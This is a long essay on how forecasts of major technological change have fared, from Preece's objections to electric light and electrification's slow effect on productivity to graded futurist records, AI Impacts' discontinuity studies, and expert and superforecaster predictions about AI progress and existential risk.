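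William Preece, electrician to the British Post Office, had a deeper objection, and published it in the *Philosophical Magazine* in January 1879. He used the laws of electric circuits to argue that subdivision would waste nearly all the light. Let E be the voltage of the generator, r the combined resistance of the generator and the main wires, and R the resistance of each lamp. If n lamps are in parallel, so that each has its own branch between the two mains, their combined resistance is R/n. The generator then supplies a current of E / (r + R/n), and each lamp gets 1/n of it, or E / (nr + R). The power in a lamp is the square of its current times its resistance:

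**power per lamp = E²R / (R + nr)²**

If nr is much larger than R, the power in each lamp is roughly proportional to 1/n². With ten times as many lamps, each gets a hundredth of the power, and all of them together get a tenth of the previous total. The light falls even further because a cooler wire turns less of its power into light. Connecting the lamps in series, one after another, gives a similar result if the voltage stays the same. Preece therefore called subdivision "an absolute ignis fatuus", or will-o'-the-wisp.

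The algebra is correct, but the result depends on the resistance of the lamps, as the formula shows when r is 1 ohm.

| Lamps in parallel | Power per lamp if R = 1 ohm | Power per lamp if R = 100 ohms | Power per lamp if R = 750 ohms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 84% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 26% | 78% |

Each column compares the power with that of a single lamp of the same kind. If R is much larger than nr, the formula reduces to E²/R, which does not depend on the number of lamps. An engineer can also keep nr small by thickening the mains and adding generators in parallel as customers join. Preece calculated correctly, but he assumed a fixed generator and mains, and lamps of low resistance like those that existed at the time.

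High resistance also solved the problem of cost. A 100-watt lamp with a resistance of 1 ohm needs 10 amperes at 10 volts, while one with a resistance of 100 ohms needs 1 ampere at 100 volts. A hundred lamps draw 1,000 amperes in the first design and 100 in the second. The mains waste power in proportion to the square of the current. If their resistance is 0.01 ohms, they waste 10,000 watts with the low-resistance lamps, as much as the lamps use, and 100 watts, or 1%, with the high-resistance lamps. Cutting the waste to 1% with low-resistance lamps would take a hundred times as much copper.

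Several people understood this before Preece's article appeared. The English inventor St George Lane-Fox filed a specification for high-resistance lamps in parallel on 9 October 1878. Edison had reached a similar view by 28 November, when he wrote that Sawyer and Man's lamp would need "enormous large conductors", according to the Thomas A. Edison Papers' *Notebook Entry* for that day. In April 1879 he applied for a patent on a lamp with about 30 feet of very thin platinum wire and an expected resistance of around 750 ohms. He still could not make the design practical, because platinum was scarce and melted too easily.

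Meanwhile Joseph Swan was showing carbon lamps in Newcastle. *The Invention of the Electric Light* (van der Kooij, 2015) explains that they used a thick rod of low resistance, which consumed too much power. Edison needed a conductor as thin as his wire that could survive as much heat as Swan's rod. In October 1879 his laboratory made a working lamp with a thin carbon filament in a vacuum.

Preece changed his mind in less than three years, after seeing Edison's system at the Paris exhibition of 1881. He told an audience in London that perhaps nobody had criticised Edison more severely than he had, and that Edison had at last solved the problem. A working system persuaded him, although he could have found the answer in his own formula.

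### What experts told Parliament in 1879

While Edison was still experimenting with platinum, the House of Commons had to decide who could sell electric light. In March 1879 Henry Raikes told the House that about 34 bills before it contained provisions for electric or other improved lighting, and that Britain might "be on the eve of a great change in our system of public lighting", according to Hansard, the official record of debates. The House appointed a select committee to consider whether local authorities should be able to adopt electric light and on what terms gas companies might supply it, but did not ask the committee to judge Edison's work.

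The House of Commons' *Report from the Select Committee on Lighting by Electricity*, from a committee chaired by the chemist Lyon Playfair, appeared in June with the witnesses' evidence. According to the report, many of the practical witnesses saw serious difficulties in adopting electric light soon, while the scientific witnesses believed that it was "destined to take a leading part in public and private illumination". The scientists based this belief on efficiency. One horsepower of energy gave 12 candles of light from burning gas, but 1,600 from an arc lamp.

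Preece, one of the witnesses, told the committee that generators had "reached almost perfection", since the best of them converted 90% of the mechanical energy into current. But he had doubts about dividing that current among small lamps.

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, expected more. He foresaw a governor that would let a generator produce only as much current as the lamps needed, but said that this would require "inventions not yet made". Pope notes that Sawyer and Man had patented such a regulator a year earlier, so even an optimistic expert could be unaware of an existing patent. According to Chest of Books' *Electrical Transmission And Storage Part 2*, Thomson also calculated that a copper wire half an inch thick could carry 21,000 horsepower for 300 miles at 80,000 volts. By Ohm's law, the wire would waste about a sixth of the power. A higher voltage delivers the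 same power with less current, which is also why high-resistance lamps are economical. Engineers were running lines at such voltages within about thirty years.

The committee found that electric light suited lighthouses, large halls, squares and railway stations, but had not yet been shown to be more economical than gas. It concluded that the light could not compete with gas in ordinary homes "in its present condition", and it had heard of no central system that could supply houses of moderate size. These careful conclusions were all true in June 1879. The committee also thought the scientific witnesses' opinions were a good reason to let the technology develop. Parliament afterwards allowed some towns to experiment with it but refused gas companies the same powers.

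After a trial at Billingsgate fish market in November 1878, *The Electric Light in London*, in The Times, judged the light suitable for streets but not yet for the inside of the market. The engineer Paget Higgs, in *The Electric Light in Its Practical Application* (1879), admitted that in many cases the subject was too new for a firm judgement. He still expected people to adopt electric light before long for many important purposes, and "ultimately for general" purposes. His forecast proved correct, and he made it without believing Edison's announcements.

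### Where caution was right

In June 1879, *Popular Science Review* published an article called "The Collapse of the Electric Light". Ptak (2008), a bookseller who writes about old science, considers its pessimism partly right, because the durable lamp was still months away and the networks to supply it took longer still. This fits what happened in London, where the authorities began lighting the Victoria Embankment with arc lamps in 1878 but went back to gas in 1884 because electricity cost too much, according to Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industry. Most middle-class households kept using gas until the end of the century. Investors who rushed into British electric lighting companies in 1882 lost most of their money.

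The law may have contributed to the delay. A second select committee reported in 1882, and The Spectator welcomed its proposal to let towns adopt electric light with a simple permission from the Board of Trade. But the Act that followed also allowed local authorities to buy out a company after 21 years, which discouraged investors, and Parliament extended the period to 42 years in 1888. A forecaster in 1879 who understood the lamp might still not have foreseen the buy-out rule or its effect on investment.

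Factories took even longer to benefit. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why electricity had so little effect on American productivity for so long. In 1899, 17 years after Edison's first central stations opened, electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Electric motors took about two more decades to provide half of factory power. Manufacturing productivity began to grow faster only in the 1920s, four decades after the first stations opened.

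David's explanation begins with the steam-powered factory, where one engine turned an overhead shaft and belts carried the motion to each machine. Machines had to stand close to the shaft, and owners built factories with several floors to keep the shafts short. When owners first adopted electricity, many replaced the steam engine with one or a few large motors and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but left the work organised as before. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build on one floor, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. But that usually required a new building, and few owners would abandon a steam-powered factory that still made money. Electricity also had to become cheaper first, which it did after 1900 as the supply companies grew.

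Productivity growth in American manufacturing, measured as output per combined unit of labour and capital, was about 5 percentage points a year higher in 1919–29 than in the previous decade. David attributed about half of this acceleration to the spread of electric motors, because industries that installed more of them tended to improve more. The estimate is not from an experiment, and other things changed at the same time, including new limits on immigration that gave owners another reason to save labour. The delay is much more certain than the share of the acceleration due to motors.

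A sceptic in 1900 could therefore have said correctly that electricity had hardly affected factory productivity, but would have been wrong to infer that its final effect would also be small. Electric motors supplied almost none of the power used in factories in 1882, under 5% in 1899 and about half in 1919. Projecting the average annual gain from 1882 to 1899 forward would have given about 11% for 1919.

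The economists who expected 3.5% growth even with very capable AI gave the slow effect of electrification as one of their reasons. David's study supports them in expecting a delay, but gives no reason to expect a small effect once businesses have reorganised. Electrification does show that a technology can change how nearly everyone lives and works without causing explosive growth, since output per person in the richest countries kept growing at its long-run rate of about 2% a year.

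More of the same evidence would not have corrected these sceptics. Another century of harvest records would have confirmed Ricardo's model, but he needed to ask whether industry still depended on the land. More tests of low-resistance lamps would have confirmed Preece's formula, but he needed to ask whether somebody could build a different lamp. A person who dismissed electric motors in 1900 needed to forecast separately when they would matter and how much.

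### Quotations that nobody can trace

Popular accounts of these disputes often make the sceptics seem more foolish than they were. In one story, a parliamentary committee declared in 1878 that Edison's ideas were "good enough for our transatlantic friends" but unworthy of practical or scientific men. Arthur C. Clarke repeated it in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), and many collections have copied it without citing a document. The Commons did not appoint its committee until 1879, and the published report recommends nothing of the kind. The chairman's interest in Edison's work also makes the story hard to believe. In *Letter from Lyon Playfair to Thomas Alva Edison, October 27th, 1879*, the chairman, Playfair, asked if he could visit Edison's laboratory before sailing home and if Edison was ready to show him the light.

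Another popular quotation has "Professor Erasmus Wilson of Oxford" predicting that the electric light would be forgotten once the Paris exhibition of 1878 closed. The collections that include it give no contemporary source, and the well-known Erasmus Wilson of the time was a London skin specialist.

The most famous example is the remark "Everything that can be invented has been invented", usually attributed to Charles Duell, who headed the United States Patent Office in 1899. The librarian Samuel Sass found no evidence that Duell said it (*A Patently False Patent Myth*, 1989). Duell's report for 1899 recorded about 3,000 more patents than the year before. The line does appear in a comic magazine, *Punch's Almanack for 1899*, where a visitor asks for a clerk to examine patents and a boy replies that none is needed.

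## How often forecasts of great change come true

People can accept or dismiss a forecast of great change, and the change can happen or not, so there are four possible outcomes. Even when every quotation is genuine, collections of quotations from sceptics who turned out to be wrong cover only the outcome in which people dismissed the forecast and the change happened.

### The selection problem

Suppose that people once made 100 strange forecasts, and five came true. The numbers in the table are invented.

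| | The change happened | It did not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people dismissed the forecast | 4 | 85 | 89 |
| Most people accepted the forecast | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

A writer who wants to make sceptics look foolish will quote the four dismissals that proved wrong. Someone who reads only those four may conclude that dismissing strange forecasts is a bad habit, although 85 of the 89 dismissals were right. Readers can't infer the error rate from the quotations, because the writer would have the same four whether people had rightly dismissed 10 forecasts or 10,000. A writer with the opposite aim could make believers look just as foolish by quoting the ten accepted forecasts that failed.

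In the full table, the sceptics dismissed 80% of the true forecasts and 89% of the false ones. A dismissal therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, which lowers the probability that a forecast will come true from 5% to only 4.5%. These sceptics were usually right because few strange forecasts come true, but they could hardly tell which ones would.

Forecasts of human extinction have their own selection problem. Anyone looking back will find that they all failed, however great the danger was, because nobody would be alive to record a success. Some forecasts of catastrophe are easier to check. In 1950 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end with human life extinct, the survivors of a catastrophe living in barbarism, or a single government controlling all the major weapons. People would have been around to see the last two, and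 neither happened, so Russell's list was incomplete. But that doesn't tell us how likely a nuclear war was.

### Forecasts of upheaval that failed

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that the battle to feed humanity was over, that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Famines killed a few million people in that decade, but the death rate fell. In a later edition Ehrlich changed "1970s" to "1970s and 1980s", and long afterwards he denied having made any predictions.

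Many people believed Ehrlich, and the book made him famous. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, criticises a scientific journal for calling him a "visionary" after his death. She points out that he wanted the United States to press India to sterilise men with several children, and to send helicopters to help. India did carry out a coercive sterilisation campaign in the 1970s, though it had many causes besides Ehrlich's book. Still, his proposal shows that people who are certain of a false forecast may be willing to coerce others because of it.

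Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, expected the opposite problem. As DeGeurin (2026) recounts in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, von Foerster and his co-authors thought that technology would keep people fed and that the population would therefore grow towards infinity. Their descendants would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". The date, a Friday the 13th, may have been partly a joke, but it came from a formula fitted to about two thousand years of estimates:

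**population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99**

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For thirty years the formula underestimated the population, so someone checking its estimates in 1990 could have called the formula cautious. The growth rate would have given a better warning, because the formula implied growth of 2.7% a year in 1990, but the population was growing by less than 2%.

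In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter". People who understood the subject rejected the forecast at once, though it is famous as an example of credulity. Some of his defenders say that he meant fusion, which was then a secret programme. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's historian searched Strauss's papers and found no evidence of this. When reporters asked Strauss a few days later about the remark and about commercial power from atomic reactors, he said that the day might be "close at hand".

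A science reporter for the New York Times took up the phrase with enthusiasm. But the president of an electricity company in Cleveland called it "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel is a fifth of the bill, for example, free fuel cuts the bill by a fifth, and the customer still has to pay for the power station, the wires and the staff. Strauss's forecast therefore belongs mostly among those that people were right to dismiss. In the same speech he also predicted that great regional famines would end, which was much closer to the truth than Ehrlich's forecast 14 years later.

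The table can be too simple, because it has no place for forecasts that come true late. Another well-known failure came in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), where the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 no robot could clear away the dishes in an ordinary house. Simon was wrong about the date, and anyone who had planned a career around it would have suffered. But a sceptic who was right to reject 1985 had not shown that machines would never do all human work.

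Forecasts that people believed and that then came true get the least attention. Few people now remember the scientists who told Parliament in 1879 that electric light had a great future.

### Grading everything a forecaster wrote

One way to avoid the selection problem is to choose forecasters for some reason other than their accuracy and grade everything they predicted. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to do this for Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They were known as the "Big Three" of science fiction for their stories, not for the accuracy of their predictions. Karnofsky describes the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022).

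Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and extracted every prediction about technology it could find. Its graders marked each one as right, wrong, or ambiguous (which included near misses), and rated its difficulty from 1 to 5, where 4 or 5 meant that the forecast went beyond the trends of its time. The results below are for forecasts of 30 years or more. Karnofsky leaves out the ambiguous ones when he calculates accuracy, and the last column gives the accuracy if they are counted as wrong.

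| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Accuracy without ambiguous cases | Accuracy if ambiguous cases are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov, all | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke, all | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein, all | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| Asimov, difficult | 10 | 11 | 7 | 48% | 36% |
| Clarke, difficult | 14 | 10 | 4 | 58% | 50% |
| Heinlein, difficult | 1 | 16 | 1 | 6% | 6% |

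In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones, and that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road. Clarke correctly predicted in 1964 that people would be able to contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their location, but in 1949 he had wrongly expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983. Heinlein's correct predictions included that there would be no time travel.

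Karnofsky judged Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad, and called the overall record "fine". He had a stake in the answer because he had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that nobody can foresee such things. His reading is reasonable for Asimov and Clarke, but the difficulty ratings may be unreliable. Both men did slightly better on difficult forecasts than on the whole set, the opposite of what one would expect. The graders knew how everything had turned out, and they may have found a bold forecast more impressive when it was right. There were also few enough forecasts that the difference could be luck.

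The software engineer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict when he took futurists from a Wikipedia list and graded their forecasts strictly as written. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has claimed to be right 86% of the time, scored 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, and the best of the group, Patrick Dixon, scored 10%. Luu could not grade several others because their forecasts were too vague or were about dates that had not yet arrived.

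Much of the gap comes from how the graders treated doubtful cases. Luu counts a near miss as a miss, but this rule explains only a small part of the difference, since marking every ambiguous case in the table wrong lowers the three writers' combined accuracy only from 44% to 37%. The graders' treatment of vague predictions probably matters more. Arb gave credit for a passage in which Asimov said that computers "may well" be used to foster creativity, and for another in which he only asked questions about computers in sport. Luu would have refused to grade either, since no outcome could have proved them wrong.

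The two projects also graded different kinds of forecast. Arb searched essays and interviews in which few predictions had dates, and assigned the rest a typical time span. Luu's list for Kurzweil was mostly specific claims about particular years. Such forecasts are more useful but fail more often. Even some of Kurzweil's successes, such as the widespread use of cochlear implants, needed little more than an existing trend to continue.

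Even the same ratings can produce different success rates, depending on how they are combined. Volunteers assessed 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019, on a scale from 1 for true to 5 for false. Of all their ratings, 12% were "true" and 52% were "false". Those figures are unreliable because, as Luu pointed out, the volunteers skipped questions as they pleased, so some predictions counted more than others. Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction instead, and only 3 of the 105 averages (3%) rounded to "true". But only 32 averages (30%) rounded to "false", because any disagreement among the raters pulls an average towards the middle of the scale. The 3% therefore makes Kurzweil look less accurate than he was.

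For *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had language models extract and grade the forecasts in one Asimov article, using a rubric like Arb's. In a typical run, the model gave the same mark as Arb's graders to 7 of the 10 forecasts that both had found. The models were generally harsher than Arb's graders. Ten forecasts are too few to show which marks were right, but this method could make it easier to grade many more writers under several grading rules at once.

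A forecaster's accuracy rate means little unless we know how hard the forecasts were. The economist Bryan Caplan has won 23 of 23 bets, but mostly by betting against people who made wild claims. If an informed person would have given each of ten forecasts a 5% chance, getting three right would be remarkable, since luck alone would produce three or more only about 1% of the time. If the same person would have given each a 95% chance, getting nine right would be slightly worse than the expected average of 9.5.

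Accuracy is also separate from confidence. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000* in 1967, and later graders judged about 45% of its forecasts accurate. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, called Kahn and Wiener grossly overconfident because he read them as claiming to be 90% to 95% sure. Karnofsky agrees that past forecasters were overconfident, but argues that they could still make interesting forecasts with a fair chance of being right. A reader can still use such forecasters' ideas, but judge how likely they are from the forecasters' record instead of their stated confidence.

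### Sudden jumps in technology

Disputes about what a forecaster meant do not arise when the record is a series of measurements. Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, used such series to study discontinuities. A discontinuity is a jump that puts a trend far ahead of where its earlier course would have taken it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last revised substantially in 2020, measures each jump in years of earlier progress:

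**size of jump = progress since the last measurement / earlier progress per year − years since the last measurement**

Suppose a machine's performance was rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If it is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress in 5 years, a jump of 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses doublings. If a quantity usually doubles every 10 years but has doubled three times in the past 5, it has jumped by 25 years.

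In *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found that 20 had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. In 15 of them, at least one jump exceeded a century of progress. Many of the trends were too short or irregular for a jump to be surprising, so AI Impacts also judged which jumps clearly departed from the earlier course. Ten events produced clear departures of more than a century.

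| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern*, late 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
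| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

The size of each jump depends on how one extends the old trend. If the size of ships was growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early. But warships had been growing along the kind of curve that von Foerster used for population, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. Ship size, like population, did not stay on the curve, and about forty years passed before anyone built a bigger ship.

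AI Impacts (2019) found these events by searching for them, starting from around ninety suggestions of changes that might have been discontinuous, so they don't show how often technology jumps in general. The group treats its figures as a loose upper limit. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance each year of a clear jump of more than a century's progress. At that rate, a given trend has about a 5% chance of such a jump in 50 years, but someone who follows a hundred unrelated trends should expect to see one every ten years or so.

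Several of the jumps happened when gradual progress passed a threshold. Aircraft became faster year by year, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then aircraft were about four times as fast as the best liners. Missiles are a clearer case because an unpowered projectile has to move at thousands of miles an hour to travel that far. Grace notes that someone who watched rockets improve faster than aircraft could have forecast this jump. Nuclear weapons also involved a threshold, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, but they used a source of energy that physicists had just discovered.

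Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by about 0.4 degrees a year, and after the 1987 discovery it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, someone who sees a jump should expect further fast progress rather than a return to the old rate.

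Jumps were much more common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to what people wanted from them. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. The huge steamship *Great Eastern* lost money for years. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for a long document. Penicillin was a great advance, but AI Impacts found no jump in progress against American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling.

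World output combines many products, so these results are some evidence against it suddenly jumping ahead by a century's worth of progress. They are much weaker evidence against explosive growth. If output has been growing by 3% a year and then grows by 30% in one year, it makes about nine years of progress in that year. That is a jump of eight years, which is too small for AI Impacts to have counted. A forecast of extreme change may therefore require only a change in the rate of progress. Such changes occurred in more than a third of the survey's trends, though few of those trends measured anything as broad as an economy.

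### What probability to start from

The graded records suggest that a bold forecast about technology has somewhere between a few per cent and about a 50 per cent chance of coming true, depending on who made it and how strictly one reads it. Most of those forecasts concerned a single device or practice. Extreme change usually requires several developments to succeed and to have very large effects, so a listener who knows nothing else about a forecast of extreme change should start near the bottom of that range or below it. A few per cent is a reasonable starting estimate, and the evidence does not support starting at zero. The estimate is a judgement, because nobody has collected and graded a representative set of such forecasts.

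Some forecasts deserve a higher starting point than others, and the forecaster's knowledge of the subject seems to matter. Luu compared his futurists with people whose forecasts he remembered as good, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who was right about half the time, and Microsoft executives of the 1990s, who had described the coming importance of the web in detail. These people knew their industries well and examined their own mistakes, while the futurists tended to apply one big idea to everything. The comparison is suggestive, but it also has a selection problem, because Luu chose the second group for its success.

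A forecaster who relies on one big idea may also distort the data to fit it. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year annually. In the United States it was then rising by about 0.2 years annually. A forecast is more credible when its author can explain what causes the trend and what would stop it. Someone could have done this for long-range missiles by working out the speed they needed.

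Forecasters often get dates wrong, and *Futurism's Track Record* advises them to use wide ranges for the timing of inventions. A listener can likewise replace a forecast's single date with a range. In 1965, for example, someone could have given Simon's machines a 2% chance of arriving by 1985 and a 30% chance of arriving by 2065. Their failure to arrive by 1985 would then have lowered the second figure only to about 29%.

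## How forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened

People who grade old predictions have to interpret vague sentences when they already know the outcome. Since 2022, researchers have avoided this problem for AI by writing precise questions and collecting probabilities in advance. Most of the questions that now have answers covered only a few years, so they test forecasts of AI progress much better than forecasts of extreme change.

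### A tournament that changed few minds

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explains the procedure in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first forecast alone, then revised their forecasts in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other, and finally each team looked at what other teams had concluded. Participants wrote more than five million words to explain their forecasts.

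| Forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Humans go extinct, from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | 12% | 2% |
| A natural event, such as an asteroid impact, causes extinction | 0.004% | About the same |
| World output grows by more than 15% in some year | 25% | 2–3% |

The experts and superforecasters agreed about natural disasters, where the geological record provides a base rate. Karger infers from this that the experts were not simply more pessimistic about everything. The groups disagreed less about how AI would progress than about its effects. Experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and superforecasters expected one by 2060. But the experts thought a year of 15% economic growth was about ten times as likely as the superforecasters did.

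*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion changed few minds on either side, although the institute offered participants money for persuading others. The paper suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because a forecast for 2100 was unlikely to embarrass them. In support, it points out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

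The two groups may also have failed to converge for more ordinary reasons. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten the subject. Of the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Under Bayes' rule, people should converge only when the evidence is more probable on one view than on the other. If good chatbots in 2025 are equally likely whether or not AI causes a catastrophe in 2080, evidence about chatbots has a likelihood ratio of 1, and neither side should change its odds of a catastrophe.

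The exact figures for extinction deserve little trust. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, the median answer was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Superforecasters are more used to probabilities, so the wording probably affects them less, but the tournament did not test this.

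### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
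|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes a probability about 2 to 4 times as high as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these likelihood ratios would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they are little more evidence than one of them alone, and they favour the experts' view by much less than 65 to 1.

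In climate technology, experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, and this made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Anyone who concluded from the AI results that forecasters always underestimate technology, and so predicted even faster progress here, would have made these errors worse.

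Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than assuming no change or extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the assumption of no change, but they did not beat extending the trend.

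A no-change rule can score better than other forecasts on average and still do badly on the questions that matter most for extreme change. Suppose 20 possible upheavals look equally likely beforehand and one of them happens. A forecaster who gives each a 5% chance gets a total logarithmic score of −3.97, while one who gives each 20% gets −5.85. Scores closer to zero are better, so the first forecaster did better overall but was less prepared for the upheaval that occurred.

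The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run risk to trust, but it found correlations close to zero between accuracy and those views. This result gives no grounds for dismissing the experts' fears because of the superforecasters' record, or for treating the experts' better forecasts of AI benchmarks as evidence that AI will cause extinction. With only 38 answers, a modest relationship could still appear later. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

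### Would AI solve a Millennium Prize Problem?

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. That August and September, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely AI was to solve another or substantially assist in solving it. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports broadly similar answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts' median was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

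Experts with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem. One expert cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. Experts with low forecasts tended to argue that olympiad problems take an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career and may need new concepts.

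Many of the low forecasts relied on the base rate of one solution in 25 years. With no adjustment for AI, that rate gives about an 18% chance that somebody solves one of the six remaining problems within five years. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, thought 25 years was the wrong period to use because the problems are much older than the prize, about 100 years old on average by his estimate. Seven problems open for 100 years each give one solution in 700 problem-years. The six remaining problems add 30 problem-years over the next five years, so the chance falls to about 4%, again with no adjustment for AI.

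Mayland explains his own forecasts of 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He began with the wording, which he read to mean that a problem counted as solved only once the Clay Institute recognised the solution. The institute's rules require that a suitable outlet publish the proof, that at least two years pass, and that mathematicians around the world generally accept it. Recognition by the end of 2027 would therefore have required publication by the end of 2025, so he could put the chance close to zero. Recognition took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture.

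Hassabis's statement influenced Mayland's forecast for 2030 the most, so Mayland had to judge whether Hassabis was serious or exaggerating. He also tried to correct for Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. A problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for a century might be easier for a machine than it sounds. Finally, he imagined that his forecast had proved wrong and asked why. He thought he was more likely to have underestimated AI than overestimated it.

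On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof that a solution of these equations can develop a singularity, where the equations break down, in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The result was confirmed in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Hassabis had been roughly right about the problem and the date, but a rival company solved it first.

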